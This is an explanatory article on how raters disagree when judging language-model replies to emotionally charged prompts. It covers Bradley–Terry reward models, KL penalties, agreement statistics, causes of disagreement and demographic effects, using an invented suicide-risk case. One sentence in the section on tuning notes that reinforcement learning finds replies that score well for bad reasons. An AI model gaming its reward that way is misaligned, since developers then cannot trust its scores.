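# Rater disagreement on emotionally charged prompts in preference learning

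## How raters' judgments shape a model, and a worked case

Preference learning is the part of training in which developers tune a language model on people's judgments of its replies. A rater (also called an annotator or labeller) reads a prompt with two or more replies and records which reply is better. Raters who read the same replies often choose differently, and the choice can matter a great deal when the prompt is about suicide, grief, abuse or an insult to a group. For example, one rater wants a reply to a bereaved man to ask about suicide at once, another finds that question cold, and the developer has to train one model on both judgments.

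Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference learning, became famous when ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of a longer process that also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly shapes style, along with preferences that nobody has managed to write down as rules. How a model answers a frightened or grieving person is largely a matter of style and such preferences. AI judges now supply some of the preference data. Lambert reports that academic work finds this data about as good as human data, but that the leading laboratories still guard their human judgments as a competitive advantage.

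### From a judgment to a tuned model

The process begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became standard. About 40 hired contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which record which of two replies to the same prompt the rater preferred. A ranking of four replies contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

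Other developers ask for a score from 1 to 5 on each reply. Most still train on orderings, according to Lambert, and some reduce even a graded answer such as "A is much better" to a record that A won. A rater who finds B dangerous then produces the same data as one who finds it slightly stiff.

When several people judge the same replies, someone must decide what to do with their answers before training continues. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate step, aggregation, in which a developer can pass along either the winning reply alone or the percentage of raters who chose it. Often there is little to aggregate because most comparisons went to one rater. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, had enough shared comparisons to combine three raters' labels on only a subset of its training data. When each pair has only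 one rater, disagreement still exists, but no single record shows it.

Next the developers fit a reward model, a model that gives any reply a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. The Bradley–Terry model links these scores to choices. Writing s(A) for the score of reply A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A leads by 1 and 88% if A leads by 2. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Each preference pair adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave the rater's choice. When A leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

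The formula includes a score for each reply but no term for the rater. Two raters who choose differently therefore affect the fit the same way as one rater who chooses inconsistently.

In the last step the language model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left alone, this process finds replies that score well for bad reasons, since the reward model is only a stand-in for people's judgment. Developers therefore subtract a charge for straying from the starting model. They maximise

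average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance, called the KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability for a reply and the starting model's, and β sets how heavily straying counts. The best solution has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive in *Direct Preference Optimization*: the tuned model's probability for a reply is the starting probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

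When β is small, that exponential magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce two replies, and one has a reward 0.5 higher, so that under the Bradley–Terry formula raters choose it 62% of the time. With β at 1, the tuned model also produces that reply over the other 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so more than 99% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that aggregation errors which look minor in the reward model can become large in the tuned model.

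Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the same solution to express a reply's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels in any comparison. Developers substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and tune the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

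### What makes a prompt emotionally charged

A prompt is emotionally charged if its writer shows distress, if its subject arouses strong feelings in the people rating the replies, or both.

In Lambert's example of distress over a mild subject, a user is panicking about a presentation they must give the next day. Few raters will find that message painful to read, though they may well disagree over whether a brisk reply (practise, sleep, stop overthinking) or a warmer one would help the user more. By contrast, a trainee social worker might calmly ask which signs of sexual abuse to look for in a small child, a subject some raters can hardly bear. A message from a woman panicking because her partner has just hit her combines the writer's distress with a painful subject.

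The writer's distress is part of the prompt, which is the same for every rater. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, therefore has its judge score the writer's emotional arousal separately from the qualities of the reply. The judge rates arousal from 1 to 5 and gives one sentence of evidence.

Raters differ in their own emotional reactions. The rater manual for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, lists subjects likely to cause distress, such as domestic violence, emergencies involving children and relapse into addiction. Raters may take a long break, postpone an item or decline to score it. The rule is humane, but it could also change the data, because if the people most affected by a subject skip it, only other raters' judgments remain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that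 raters under sustained strain come to favour replies that validate the writer unconditionally. This is a hypothesis with a list of predictions, and it still needs direct evidence from raters.

The most serious prompts are a small share of what models receive. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports the company's estimate that between 0.07% and 0.15% of weekly users have conversations related to mental health, and that OpenAI evaluates its models on high-risk test prompts as well as everyday traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped improve how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress.

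### The worked case

One example runs through the later sections. It is invented, including the scores.

Three weeks after his wife's death, a man writes to a chatbot that he sees no point in going on. He may mean that life without her is empty, or that he is thinking of killing himself, and the message does not settle which. The developer has four candidate replies:

- Reply A asks outright about suicide and gives a crisis line.
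- Reply B stays with his grief and gives no crisis line.
- Reply C acknowledges the grief, then asks gently whether he is safe.
- Reply D is a bland condolence.

Ten raters score every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Six of them give one set of scores and four give another.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six raters | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Four raters | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

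Each rater's scores add up to 14, so neither group is harsher than the other, but the groups rank the replies differently. No rater places C first or gives it less than 4.

Four replies make six preference pairs. All ten raters prefer both B and C to D. On the other four pairs, the same six raters prefer A to every other reply and C to B, while the remaining four raters have the opposite preference on each pair.

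### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Ten raters form 45 pairs. When choosing between A and B, 15 pairs of raters agree on A and 6 agree on B, so agreement is 21 out of 45, or 47%. For B against D, it is 100%. The average over all six preference pairs is 64%, but no single preference pair has that level of agreement.

Percent agreement includes agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose two raters check 100 replies for dangerous advice, and each marks 90 as harmless and 10 as dangerous. If they marked at random in those proportions, both would say "harmless" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the replies and "dangerous" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Now suppose they read the replies and agree on 84 of them, calling 82 harmless and 2 dangerous. Their 84% agreement looks high but is only two percentage points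 above chance. They agreed on only 2 of the 18 replies that at least one of them called dangerous.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and negative when they disagree systematically. In the example of the 100 replies, it is roughly 0.1. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing judgments, and for numerical scores it penalizes large gaps more than small ones. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard data below that.

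For the bereaved man's replies, the average squared gap between two raters' scores for the same reply is 1.87. Between any two of the 40 scores, regardless of reply, it is 2.56. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.87/2.56, or 0.27, and a researcher following the usual convention would discard these scores.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies rather than between people scoring the same reply. It has several versions, and a reader needs to know which one a paper used. In its simplest version, the ICC for the worked case is 0.33 for a single rater's score, which describes how well one rater stands in for another. It is 0.83 for the average of all ten raters, which describes how closely this panel's averages should match those of another ten people drawn from the same population. A panel's averages can be very steady even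 when its members split 6–4 on most of the comparisons.

On ordinary prompts, raters choosing between two replies agree a little under three-quarters of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced their training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported about 73%, ranging from 65% on the hardest comparisons to 85% on the easiest. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so these raters are a bit less than halfway between chance and full agreement.

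*HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support dialogue, found 79.5% agreement between human raters. Its replies and raters were different from InstructGPT's, so comparing the two shows little about whether raters disagree more on emotional subjects. Disagreement in *HEART* clustered in emotionally ambiguous cases, on which the five raters had no clear consensus. Language models acting as judges matched the human raters 78.7% of the time overall and 61.3% of the time in the ambiguous cases.

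*Incongruent Positivity* (2025) had raters judge which of two supportive replies gave more emotional relief. Within the same dataset, raters agreed less when the writer's concern was severe than when it was mild. For severe concerns, agreement was 0.57 on kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance. The paper attributes the drop to real ambiguity in such messages, not careless rating. That may be right, but careless rating could also produce a kappa of 0.57.

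Coyne's more basic reservation is that an agreement statistic makes sense as a test of quality only if raters ought to converge, whether on the designers' wishes or on some fact. If developers recruited raters to represent a population that is itself divided, a good sample should produce low agreement. So the alpha of 0.27 could mean that some of the ten raters are wrong about what the man needs, or that people differ over what a good reply is.

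### Four ways to handle the 6–4 split

Averaging reduces the ten judgments to one target, through a majority vote, a mean score, or a Bradley–Terry score for each reply fitted to all the comparisons. Modelling the judgments as a distribution preserves the disagreement, either with a soft label (0.6 for A over B and 0.4 for B over A) or with a distributional reward model, which predicts the spread of raters' scores as well as their centre. Down-weighting gives less influence on training, or none, to contested comparisons or to raters the developer considers unreliable. Escalation passes the decision to someone else, such as whoever sets the written rules, a clinician, a deliberating group or the public.

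## Kinds of disagreement and how to tell them apart

The right way to handle a 6–4 split depends partly on what caused it. A vote for reply B can come from a misclick or a moral conviction, and the record doesn't show which.

### Six explanations for one split

The simplest explanation is a slip, where a rater misclicks, misreads the instructions or mixes up the two replies. If one of the four raters who favoured B meant to give A the 5 and B the 2, the true split is 7–3. But slips are unlikely to explain the whole split. If all ten raters preferred A and each had a 10% chance of recording the wrong choice, four or more would do so only about 1% of the time. The four raters' scores also matched one another's on all four replies, which independent slips would almost never produce.

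Raters can disagree because they interpret an unclear prompt differently. Six raters may be picturing a bereaved man who is thinking of suicide, and four a man whose life feels empty, though all ten might agree about what each of those men needs. A developer can check for this by adding a sentence that clarifies the prompt. If the man also writes that he would never harm himself, the six should move towards B. If he writes that he has thought about how he would do it, the four should move towards A.

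The disagreement is a matter of taste if all ten raters read the message the same way and consider both replies safe, but some prefer a plain question and others a slower, warmer manner. In that case, rewriting A in B's tone, while keeping the crisis line and the question about suicide, should lead the four who preferred B to choose A.

Raters can also read the criterion differently. If a developer asks ten raters to pick the more "helpful" reply, six may look for information and four for comfort. They might still agree about the replies themselves. If the developer asked two separate questions, all ten could say that A is more informative and B more comforting.

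Some raters have no settled preference and would choose differently next week if something else struck them first. A majority on a single comparison doesn't rule this out, because ten people tossing coins would split 6–4 or more unevenly about 75% of the time. Asking the same raters again can show whether their choices are stable.

The last possibility is a conflict of values. The raters agree about what the man might mean, what each reply does and what "helpful" means, and each would make the same choice if asked again a week later. Six of them think overlooking a suicidal man is far worse than offending a grieving one. The other four think a mourner deserves company, and that giving a crisis line number to everyone who talks this way treats grief as a danger sign. Clearer instructions wouldn't resolve this disagreement. A researcher can confidently identify a conflict of values only after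 trying the other tests and asking the raters for their reasons.

Real splits probably mix several kinds of disagreement. Of the four votes for B, one could be a slip, two could come from a different reading of the message, and only the last might reflect a conviction about grief.

### Causes of disagreement in ordinary preference data

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets of open-ended requests, most of which came from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four raters compared each pair and marked a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores.

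They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one recorded more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had a rater who significantly preferred it. Replies A and B to the bereaved man would fall in this group, since every rater scores them at least two points apart.

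To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed with each other. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request open to several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
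| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

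None of the ten categories is about emotion. If one reply comforts and the other informs, a coder would have to put the pair in another category, perhaps taste or safety. Disagreements over values fall mainly under the categories for safety and refusals, which are far more common in MultiPref, probably in part because it takes some of its prompts from a collection Anthropic made for training models to be harmless.

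Of the disagreements in the table, those over refusals are closest to the bereaved man's case. Raters disagreed about how to refuse in 20% of diverging MultiPref pairs and about whether to refuse in only 5%. In one example, the prompt asks why Latinos are privileged. Neither reply accepts the premise, but one gently broadens the question and the other corrects the user. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge contested pairs of refusals, it chose the reply that encouraged professional help 77% of the time and rejected it 12% of the time. An AI judge might favour reply A for a similar reason, even if human raters were evenly split.

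These percentages may not be reliable. The three coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2. By the usual convention, 0.68 is barely high enough for tentative conclusions and 0.62 is too low for any. The coders also inferred causes from the text. Two replies nearly always differ in length, so length is nearly always a possible explanation. Showing that length influenced the raters would require shortening the longer reply and asking them again.

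Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, take the same results to show that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error. The taxonomy can't support that number, because its "errors" category covers faults in the replies, which raters may overlook or weigh differently, and it has no category for misclicks. It does show that a reader can find a sensible reason for most of the disagreements. Such disagreements are still a problem for ordinary reward models, which Zhang and colleagues found to score many contested pairs as decisively as pairs that raters agree on.

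### Testing whether a preference exists

A rater may choose B without having a sensible reason, even when one exists. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings express no real preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings. The argument builds on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, so describing the same outcome as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate" leads to different choices.

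Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types:

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Suggested handling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task requires an answer | Large swings when the same item returns | Exclude or down-weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | Different scores for equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
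| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty task | Illogical scores, such as a high one for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not fully formed | Similar answers across times and wordings | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

These types don't correspond one-to-one with the six explanations. Taste and values both count as genuine preferences, while slips and different readings of the criterion both count as measurement failures. "No settled preference" covers both non-attitudes and constructed preferences, which the researchers distinguish by the item's content. If the item gives nobody a reason to prefer anything, they call an unstable rating a non-attitude. If the item raises several legitimate considerations, they call it a constructed preference and assume the rater weighed those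 considerations differently on different days.

The tests check whether a rater's judgment stays the same when something that shouldn't affect it changes. A researcher can repeat an item on another day, reword it without changing its meaning, or show the two replies in the opposite order. A fourth test compares a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. The score on the repeat test is the share of items on which the rater gives the same answer both times. A rater who matches on 10 of 20 repeated pairs does no better than chance. For scores out of 100, a gap of up to 15 points can count as a match.

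Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. This is cheap: in their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, had ten people judge the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first answers. Choices of "slightly better" were so unstable that the study tested its models only on choices of "much better". Recording how strongly a rater prefers a reply, as well as which reply they prefer, therefore gives developers one of the few available clues to whether the preference will last.

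Ghafouri and colleagues had to work with existing data, which rarely include deliberate repeats. They chose PRISM, in which people from many countries score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people score how harmful prompts are. They used a program to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

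| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of ratings on similar prompts | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |
| Average gap between the two scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

These figures probably overstate how unstable people are. The program matched prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs also had matching replies. Someone who scores two different replies to the same question 20 points apart may be reporting a real difference between them. In an appendix, 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold are inconsistent, so the rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included.

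PluriHarms has a similar problem. In most of its pairs, the researchers think the two prompts deserve different scores. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful.

The stricter analysis uses 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave a friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model; such an answer can look either balanced or evasive. In one of the measurement artifacts, the reply only repeated the user's prompt and received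 scores of 47 and 1.

The 57% and the other percentages describe only conflicting scores, not ratings in general, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for that conflict. They also assigned the classes themselves, partly by asking whether anybody could plausibly hold a preference about such content. That criterion nearly guarantees that generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, count as non-attitudes, and all 18 did. The score of 10 for a friendly greeting could just as well be a mistake. The cases provide very little evidence about emotionally charged prompts, since only four of the 44 involved ethical, political or moral content. The researchers classed none of those four as non-attitudes.

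The wording test is more convincing. In each of three PluriHarms prompt pairs, the two prompts make the same request in different words, and 17% of the 281 paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

A fourth pair is closer to this subject. Both prompts ask which common objects people use to injure themselves, but one adds that the writer wants to avoid the risks. The researchers expected raters to find that version less harmful, but about 11% rated it more harmful by over 15 points. The researchers interpret this as a sign of non-attitudes. However, a rater could reasonably see the added sentence as a cover story, or as a hint that the writer is in danger.

 

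Consistency tests can't detect a rater who consistently interprets the criterion differently from other raters. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting will choose the more comforting reply regardless of the day, the wording or the order of the replies, and so will seem to have a genuine preference for it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the words, or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups. A developer might respond to differences in values by offering different users different replies, but should first rewrite the question if raters are interpreting it differently.

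An inconsistent rater's choices can still be useful. A rater who picks A on three days out of four has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. They object to treating that rater the same as one who has no view or one who is reacting to the order of the replies. How raters are classified matters because removing the least consistent ones changes some majority verdicts.

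### Conflicts that a forced choice creates

Sometimes two raters disagree only because they had to pick one reply. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three replies to a prompt were acceptable, and let them accept as many as they liked. The 107 prompts covered topics such as religion, language and workplace fairness, and three people judged each one. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority. On 44 prompts there was no single most accepted reply, so any method that picks one winner would have had to break the tie arbitrarily.

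Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can create the convergence developers think they are measuring, since it always yields a winner. A forced choice can also create apparent conflict, because two people who would happily accept either reply may pick different ones and be recorded as disagreeing.

In the worked case, the ranking of the replies depends on the question asked. If the ten raters name only their favourite, A gets six votes, B gets four and C gets none. If a score of 4 or more counts as acceptable, all ten accept C, six accept A and four accept B. If a 3 is enough, all ten accept B as well, but four still reject A, the majority's favourite.

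The 79% figure can't show that participants agreed on particular replies. They accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, two or more replies would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The figure does show that people accept many replies when allowed to. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of agreement. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted some pragmatic advice, and two also accepted a reply that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it offered realistic options.

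Letting raters declare a tie would remove some of these false conflicts. Xu and colleagues distinguish a tie, in which ten people agree that A and B are equally good, from a disagreement, in which ten people with strong feelings split 5–5. If raters are forced to choose, the two groups can look the same.

### Perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that datasets should keep raters' differing judgments, because the differences can carry information that a single "correct" label discards. It began in research on how people interpret sentences. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) draws on experiments the pair published in 2013 to argue against the ideal of one true label for each sentence. It proposes "crowd truth", in which many people label the same sentence and their answers together represent the range of reasonable interpretations.

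A perspectivist doesn't have to accept Aroyo and Welty's further claim that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative". A developer can keep all ten raters' judgments of the bereaved man's message and still accept that he either is or isn't thinking of killing himself, regardless of what they think.

*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) describes CrowdTruth, the method that came out of this work. It argues that disagreement goes unseen because researchers tend to use too few raters to capture the range of opinion and to combine their answers by majority vote. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then showed that people keep disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another even as researchers collect more ratings. Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that tests of models should take disagreement into account, and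 Plank gave it its current name, human label variation.

Xu and colleagues write that researchers first discarded variation between raters as noise and later used it as a signal to improve their models. They argue that preference learning should go further and treat this variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), because it embodies the plurality of human values. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, also object to treating disagreement as technical noise, which they call a fallacy.

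The basic argument has four premises:

1. Raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than error.
2. Their disagreement then carries information about the prompt or about people.
3. Reducing the judgments to one label destroys that information.
4. The model's users differ in similar ways, so they lose something when the information is gone.

Developers should therefore keep the individual judgments. Xu and colleagues add that plurality is valuable in itself. If so, developers should keep the judgments even if doing so doesn't improve a model's performance.

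Some disagreement is legitimate. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves, then judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said yes, 17 said the first sentence left it open, and one said the two sentences contradicted each other. The answer the 17 gave is reasonable, since what is generally true of technology might not be true of electronics. A majority vote loses information about such disagreement, because it gives the same label after a 6–4 split as after a unanimous vote.

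It is hard to tell which disagreements are informative. The single vote for "contradiction" looks more like a mistake than a perspective. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how readers connect sentences, objects more generally that some variation is only error from misinterpretation. Xu and colleagues avoid this objection by using "human label variation" to mean only legitimate disagreement. But a developer still has to work out which votes are legitimate, and Xu and colleagues concede that nobody can yet do this reliably. Asking raters to explain their labels helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

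*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors and reserves the word "disagreement" for variation that leaves the basic preference between replies intact. The ten raters' labels fit neither category. Each ranks the four replies in a coherent order, but the raters differ on whether A or B is better.

The premise about users depends on who the raters are. If none of the ten has lost a partner, storing their scores separately won't capture a widower's perspective. Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting raters as one would for a careful survey, by defining the population the model should serve and setting quotas for the groups within it.

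The objection about error is a stronger argument against trusting every judgment than against keeping them all. A developer who stores ten separate scores can remove a mistake found later, but can't recover the other votes if only the winner was stored. The claim that variation is an end in itself doesn't settle the harder question of which reply the man should get. Xu and colleagues suggest the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions.

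## How far a rater's identity explains the disagreement

Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting raters by quota, which makes most sense if people of different ages, genders or backgrounds judge replies differently. On average they often do, but people within each group also differ a great deal, and knowing a rater's demographics helps very little in predicting how they will judge a particular reply.

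### Three claims about groups

The statement that women find a reply more toxic than men do could mean that women rate it as more toxic on average, that knowing a rater's gender helps predict the rating, or that women share a perspective on such replies. The first can be true even if the other two are false.

Suppose 2,000 raters choose between reply A, which asks the bereaved man about suicide, and reply B, which responds only to his grief. Half the raters are under 40, and 65% of them choose A, compared with 55% of the older raters, so the overall split is 60–40, as in the worked case. With this many raters, a ten-point gap would almost never arise by chance, so the two age groups do differ on average.

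Without knowing a rater's age, the best guess for their choice is A, which is right 60% of the time. Knowing their age does not make the prediction more accurate, because A is still the best guess for both age groups.

Raters in the same age group don't have a shared perspective either. Two younger raters agree 54.5% of the time, two older raters 50.5%, and a younger and an older rater 51.5%. An older rater is slightly more likely to agree with a younger rater than with another older one.

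Age still matters to a developer choosing a panel, because hiring only younger raters would turn a 60–40 split into 65–35. But inferring an individual's view from the group's average is a mistake, known as the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that white raters may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but that doesn't make it true of every white rater.

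### Group averages among 1,095 raters

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Some prompts were insults, such as one asking why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. The replies came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five of the 1,761 prompt–reply pairs for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

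Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, but Ali and colleagues counted any difference between ratings as disagreement, and each pair had about three raters. By this measure, even people with broadly similar opinions would often disagree. For example, if three people each independently give a reply a 4 half the time, a 3 a quarter of the time and a 5 a quarter of the time, they would disagree 84% of the time.

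To see which groups rated differently, the researchers merged the five-point scale into disagree, neutral and agree, and fitted a regression for each of the five dimensions. The results are odds ratios, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 40% chance, for example, has odds of 40/60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 0.82 for men on toxicity means a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating are 0.82 times those of a woman of the same age, country, politics and ethnicity. Asterisks mark the statistically significant results.

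| | Toxicity | Stereotypical bias | Emotional awareness | Sensitivity | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men (compared with women) | 0.82* | 0.79* | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Conservatives (with liberals) | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.27* | 1.28* | 1.00 |
| Black raters (with white raters) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.44* | 1.58* | 1.11 |
| Ages 51–60 (with 18–30) | 0.91 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.59* |
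| Germany (with the US) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The paper's abstract describes the first result as men rating replies "18% less toxic". This is easy to misread as an 18% lower score, but it refers to the odds. If 40% of women agree that a reply is toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 implies that about 35% of comparable men do. Similarly, if 40% of white raters consider a reply emotionally aware, about 49% of Black raters would. If 40% of liberals do, about 46% of conservatives would. (The abstract gives 27.9% as the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness, but that number comes from the regression on sensitivity.)

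The full regressions contain 70 comparisons. Seven are significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce three or four. Most of the seven have p-values well below that threshold, and the weakest result, for conservatives on emotional awareness, has a p-value of 0.01.

These differences between averages are real but modest. The invented age gap in the choice between A and B has an odds ratio of 1.52, larger than the effects on toxicity and emotional awareness, yet it did not help predict an individual's choice.

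Raters in the same group also show little sign of a shared perspective. Ali and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings within each group. It was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among white raters and 0.44 among Black raters. All are low by the usual convention. Careless rating may account for some of the disagreement, but people who shared a perspective on toxicity should agree more than this. Models fine-tuned on different groups' ratings still differed somewhat, because training responds to average ratings.

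### Earlier studies

Researchers were studying who finds what offensive before chatbots became popular. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran two online studies in which Americans rated the toxicity of short texts. They distinguished anti-Black language, African American English and vulgar words, and recorded raters' race, gender, politics and attitudes. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), which later gave the same attitude questionnaires to language models, lists 27 questions on seven attitudes: support for free speech, concern about hate speech, racist beliefs, traditionalism, language purism, empathy and altruism.

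Conservative raters judged anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, and texts in African American English more toxic, according to the summary in *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026). These effects would partly cancel out in a single average across both kinds of text. Asking how a group rates "offensive language" therefore makes little sense without specifying what the texts contain.

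The DICES dataset (2023) contains ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations. In one part, 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations, answering yes, no or unsure to questions about harm. Filtering out low-quality raters left 104. Because everyone judged every conversation, differences between groups can't come from one group getting worse conversations. Homan and colleagues argued in 2024 that single demographic characteristics are too crude for studying safety judgments. They found differences between groups defined by combinations of characteristics, particularly race and gender.

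PRISM (2024) covered far more countries but had less control over what people rated. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, talked with 21 language models and scored the replies. Since participants chose the topics, a difference between two countries' scores may partly reflect what people in each country asked about.

### Predicting one rater's judgment

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) point out in *PluriHarms* that the prompts in DICES and PRISM were not chosen for dividing people. For their own dataset, they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and selected 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range. One of the more divisive prompts is a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A hundred Americans rated the harmfulness of all 150 prompts from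 0 to 100 and answered questionnaires about their background, values and empathy.

Ten of the 13 rater traits tested were significant predictors of the ratings, but together they explained only 2.3% of the variation. Adding combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues reply that traits could never explain much, because most of the variation is between prompts. That is a fair point, but traits still explain only about 3% of the variation that prompt features leave unexplained, or about 9% with their combinations.

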